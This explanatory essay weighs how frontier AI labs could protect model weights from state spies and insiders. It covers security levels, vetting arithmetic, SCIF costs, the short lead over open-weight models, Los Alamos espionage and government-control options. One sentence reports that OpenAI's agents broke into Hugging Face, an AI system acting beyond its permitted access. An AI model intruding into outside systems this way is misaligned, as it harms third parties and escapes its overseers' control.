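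The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That would help if a model got out of control, but a company can't shut down a stolen copy running on the thief's own machines.

The government could also reward labs for better security instead of ordering it. Thiergart suggested giving labs that reach SL4 or SL5 cheaper power or exemptions from some building regulations. Either would be valuable to a company trying to open data centres quickly, but somebody would first have to verify that the lab had reached the level. A later RAND report on enforcing security standards at AI labs takes models from the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries. In the nuclear industry, federal inspectors visit plants and have mock attackers test the guards,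 which is a much stricter check than reading a company's own framework.

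## Should AI labs be secured like classified sites?

The government controls a classified site much more tightly than a nuclear plant, which a company runs under federal inspection. It decides who may enter the site and whether the building is secure enough, and it can prosecute people who reveal what they learned inside. Some people who expect AI to decide future wars want frontier labs, or at least their most sensitive parts, to be controlled this way. Others think this would damage research and public oversight more than it would hinder spies.

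### Can a company hold off a state alone?

The best-known argument for state involvement is in Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who had warned its board about Chinese infiltration. He wanted to protect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He wrote that protecting it from a top-priority Chinese operation is "only possible with government help". A government can vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison, and its agencies have long experience of foreign spies.

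He relied partly on an unnamed security expert. The expert thought China could probably steal an AGI's weights even after a private crash programme, and that getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would take something close to a government project. Outsiders can't check how the expert reached that figure.

Later evidence supports Aschenbrenner's low opinion of the labs' defences. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against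 sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level.

A company at SL3 may still be able to go further. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". Aschenbrenner also thought private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to destroy the firm's advantage.

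Staff are the hardest problem for a company without a government's powers. Nevo of RAND told Rodriguez and Harris that no lab's chief executive could be 98 percent sure of each of 50 employees. Even if a chief executive could, giving all 50 full access to the weights would leave almost a two-thirds chance that at least one would leak them.

If government vetting raised that 98 percent to 99.9 percent, the chance of a leak would fall to about 5 percent. But a lab that kept its own vetting and gave only five people access would cut the chance to about 10 percent. Both calculations assume that employees decide independently, and nobody knows the true percentages.

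Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. No public evidence settles whether he was right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a lab may never learn that someone has leaked an idea.

### Do the labs have to decide early?

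Thiergart and colleagues want labs to start preparing years before they need SL5, because some of the buildings and hardware take that long to arrange. This argument is more convincing for data centres and chips than for offices.

Adamo Security, which builds SCIFs, says even the smallest project rarely takes less than six months from bidding to move-in. According to Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF*, soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive. Both companies benefit if customers start early, but their figures suggest that a lab could have a secure meeting room within a year or two of deciding to build one.

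The *International AI Safety Report* expects securing hardware supply chains and facilities to take years. So a lab that waited could move its research discussions behind thick walls fairly quickly, but its weights would still be running on chips that don't meet the SL5 design.

### The cost in money and speed

There seems to be no public estimate of what it would cost to bring a whole lab to SL4 or SL5. SCIF prices give a rough idea of the cost for the offices. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts them at $350 to $1,000 a square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 for large SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones.

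A lab that gave 500 researchers 200 square feet each would need 100,000 square feet, which would cost about $50 million at the price for large SCIFs. That is less than the $78 million it cost to train GPT-4. The estimate leaves out data centres, whose shielding and cooling would be much harder to price.

Delay could cost far more than construction. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, a delay of about five weeks would cost as much as the secure office. The estimate was made for slow permits and grid connections, but a security inspection that held up the opening would have the same effect.

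Specialist staff are also expensive. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that companies are paying former spies $500,000. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. If all 56 had stayed and earned that much, they would cost $28 million a year, but this is probably an overestimate.

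The effect on research speed is the hardest to measure. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the labs' security, said stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting what employees can access, which could both slow development. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries, according to The Indian Express.

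OpenAI has answered such criticism by saying that protecting its technology is "a matter of national importance", but it hasn't said how much speed it would give up. Its actions are better evidence. OpenAI paused some training and moved engineers to security after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so DePue's claim is too strong if taken literally. But the company did this after a public embarrassment, and it might be less willing to slow down for a threat nobody can see.

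Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow research. He argues that a lab that works 10 percent more slowly than its competitors may lose customers to them, but that the United States is better off if every lab accepts the same delay and keeps its secrets. This is a good argument for a rule that binds all the labs, but it doesn't show that the government has to run them.

### Does theft matter if rivals soon catch up?

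Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in capability was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

With such a short lead, strict security may cost more time than it saves. Suppose that a theft would wipe out a lab's whole lead and that security would certainly prevent it. A 10 percent slowdown costs the lab 1.2 months of progress a year, so with a four-month lead, the security is worth it only if the yearly chance of theft would otherwise exceed 30 percent:

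| Slowdown from security | Break-even yearly chance of theft, four-month lead | Break-even yearly chance of theft, two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 30% | 5% |
| 30 percent | 90% | 15% |

The table counts only the lost lead, not any harm the thief does with the model. A lab may also have unreleased models that are further ahead than Epoch's comparison suggests.

Rivals can also catch up without a break-in. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote in a joint report that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. The committees also described an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. According to an American developer, it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general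 release five months earlier.

Stolen weights may also become less valuable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future where training costs stay flat while the computing needed to run a model grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the training cost but still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model widely. This would discourage a criminal gang more than a state with its own data centres.

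#### Why a few months could still matter

Nevo worries most that someone will use a stolen model to do something terrible, which a better model at another company would not prevent. A few months can also give potential victims time to prepare. According to Gupta, US officials disclosed in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards. If the labs can keep it secret for even four months, banks and governments have that long to start replacing the vulnerable encryption. The officials said the risk was not yet immediate and widespread.

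A short lead would matter even more if AI did most AI research. If AI systems made research ten times as fast as it is today, a four-month lead would contain more than three years of progress at the current pace. A thief who stole those systems and had enough chips could speed up their own research in the same way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage and make an international race worse.

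Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. His argument depends on AI greatly accelerating research and on the leading lab using its extra time for safety.

For a lab close to that point, even the SL5 Task Force's six-month target for switching on SL5 is longer than Epoch's four-month gap. A lab that waited until it had a dangerous model might finish securing it after a comparable one was free to download. To finish sooner, it would have to decide to adopt SL5 before it knew what the model could do.

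### Foreign staff, outside scrutiny and power

US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so a lab that required them for all staff would lose many of the foreign researchers the industry depends on. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Some Americans might leave too. Aschenbrenner's list of measures includes constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", and it would be hard to persuade researchers who often move between companies to accept these.

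Classification would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a lab's models are safe. Evaluators with security clearances could work inside but might be unable to publish what they found. At a classified site, a dispute like the one over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR could lead to a prosecution.

Foreign governments would see even less. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether strong security is bad because it restricts international visibility. A government that can't tell what a rival's lab is doing may assume the worst and speed up its own work. According to *AI Security Priorities*, hardware that controls access to weights might help by letting a lab prove to other countries how it was using a model.

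Secrecy would also concentrate power. Only a few executives and officials would know what the strongest models could do, and few smaller companies could afford to meet the same rules. This is a serious drawback, but weak security wouldn't necessarily spread power more widely. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, another secretive organisation would have the model, and the public would be no better informed.

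### Wartime Los Alamos

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls information security that could keep out a superpower "implausible". It instead proposes defending against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideological insiders. A public release of weights that could help people make weapons of mass destruction might be worse than theft by a rival state, because nobody could undo it.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the most obvious historical test. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, was a remote, guarded site run for the army. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, reports that no German or Japanese spy penetrated the project. The FBI and the project's security officers also foiled many early Soviet attempts to recruit scientists. They watched the people the Soviets had contacted and, where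 possible, had them drafted into the army and assigned elsewhere.

At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union despite the site's security: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Guards were little use against people who were allowed to be there. Fuchs and Hall had volunteered for ideological reasons, so there was no bribe to detect.

Compartments worked better against some spies than others. Seborer, an electrical technician, probably knew a good deal about the bomb's firing circuit but had only a limited view of the project, according to *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021). Fuchs, a theoretical physicist, had helped develop the implosion bomb, which used explosives to crush its core, and knew as much about it as anyone. The project couldn't have kept the design from him without losing his work. An AI lab would have the same difficulty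 with a senior researcher.

Banning foreigners would have excluded Fuchs, a German who had become British, but not the other three. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the construction of the first nuclear reactor in 1942 and became an American citizen only in 1944.

Secrecy about the research itself had mixed results. Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists, who had mismeasured graphite, chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner considers this decisive, though some historians doubt that secrecy made so much difference. But the sudden drop in published fission research alerted the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, who wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

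OSTI concludes that keeping Soviet spies out was probably impossible, because so many Americans sympathised with communism and the Soviet network was already so large. It estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet test came about four years after the first American one, so without spies the gap might have been at least five years. The United States therefore kept most of its lead even though secrets leaked from the classified site.

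A theft from an AI lab might help a rival more than Klaus Fuchs's spying at Los Alamos helped the Soviet Union. The Soviets had a design almost identical to the American one but still had to produce the nuclear material and build the bomb. A thief with a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Los Alamos is therefore a better comparison for the theft of algorithmic insights than for the theft of weights. However, a lab can limit how fast weights leave a building, and Los Alamos could not do that with the knowledge in Fuchs's head.

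How the spies were discovered is an argument for government help, even without government control. US codebreakers exposed Fuchs years after he left Los Alamos, largely by reading Soviet messages in a project called VENONA, which no company could have done. But officials never prosecuted Hall, because they would have had to reveal VENONA in court. A lab therefore can't assume the government will share everything it knows.

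### The options

These options can be combined, and each would leave some of the threat in place:

| Option | Who supports or uses it | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run security | The labs now, with differing views on how much the law should require | Open doors, loose access and many ordinary thefts | Limited vetting and little knowledge of foreign operations |
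| Government help with vetting and threat intelligence | Rosen; Anthropic favours cooperation | Missed warnings and false answers that only official records could expose | Weak buildings and chips, and spies the government doesn't know about |
| Cleared facilities for a few projects | RAND, for special uses | Poor protection of the most sensitive models | Copies and research kept elsewhere |
| Full government control | Aschenbrenner comes closest | The lack of legal power, and competition that rewards weak security | Loyal-seeming insiders, plus less scrutiny and fewer foreign staff |

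#### Company-run security

AI labs have already hired people from intelligence agencies and adopted some of their methods. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

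Former officials bring experience to labs, but they no longer have their legal powers or access to secret files. In a filing before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that states might pressure staff after they joined. The legal minimum standards Neuberger wants would make every lab pay for better security but would not give labs access to government files.

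#### Government help

Rosen wants the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Thiergart and colleagues suggest three ways to get government help with vetting: classified contracts, agreements to share information, or new legal powers. Classified contracts would be the easiest legally, but vetting under them could miss a researcher who has access to the weights and does no government work.

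Officials could help labs by sharing intelligence, without moving anyone into a SCIF. However, they reportedly failed to pass on what they knew to Jensen Huang at Nvidia.

#### Cleared facilities for a few projects

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes special sites that do little except run finished models. They would have limited outside connections and fixed software. The government or a company could build them now with proven technology, for national security work, emergency response and trials.

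The sites are unsuitable for most research because their software is fixed. A lab would still train its models elsewhere, and a thief could try to steal them there instead. The approach therefore works best for a model that stays inside a secure site from the start of training, but that would require a much larger and more flexible facility.

Government accreditation could at least remove a weakness in the SL5 standard, under which a lab's own security chief certifies the building. As Plante Moran explains, a SCIF isn't finished until an agency's accrediting official accepts it, after design reviews, inspections and tests.

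#### Full government control

Aschenbrenner's model would put all researchers in SCIFs and protect data centres like the most secure military bases. It would need cleared staff, continual testing by the NSA or a similar agency, and tight limits on who knew what. If the government imposed the same rules on every American lab, none could gain an advantage by skimping on security.

He would apply this protection to the data centres that run the models as well as those that train them, because a thief can copy the weights from either. But a model in an isolated data centre can't answer millions of customers over the internet. A government that wanted the full protection would have to keep the strongest models off the market, and someone would have to replace the revenue that pays for building them.
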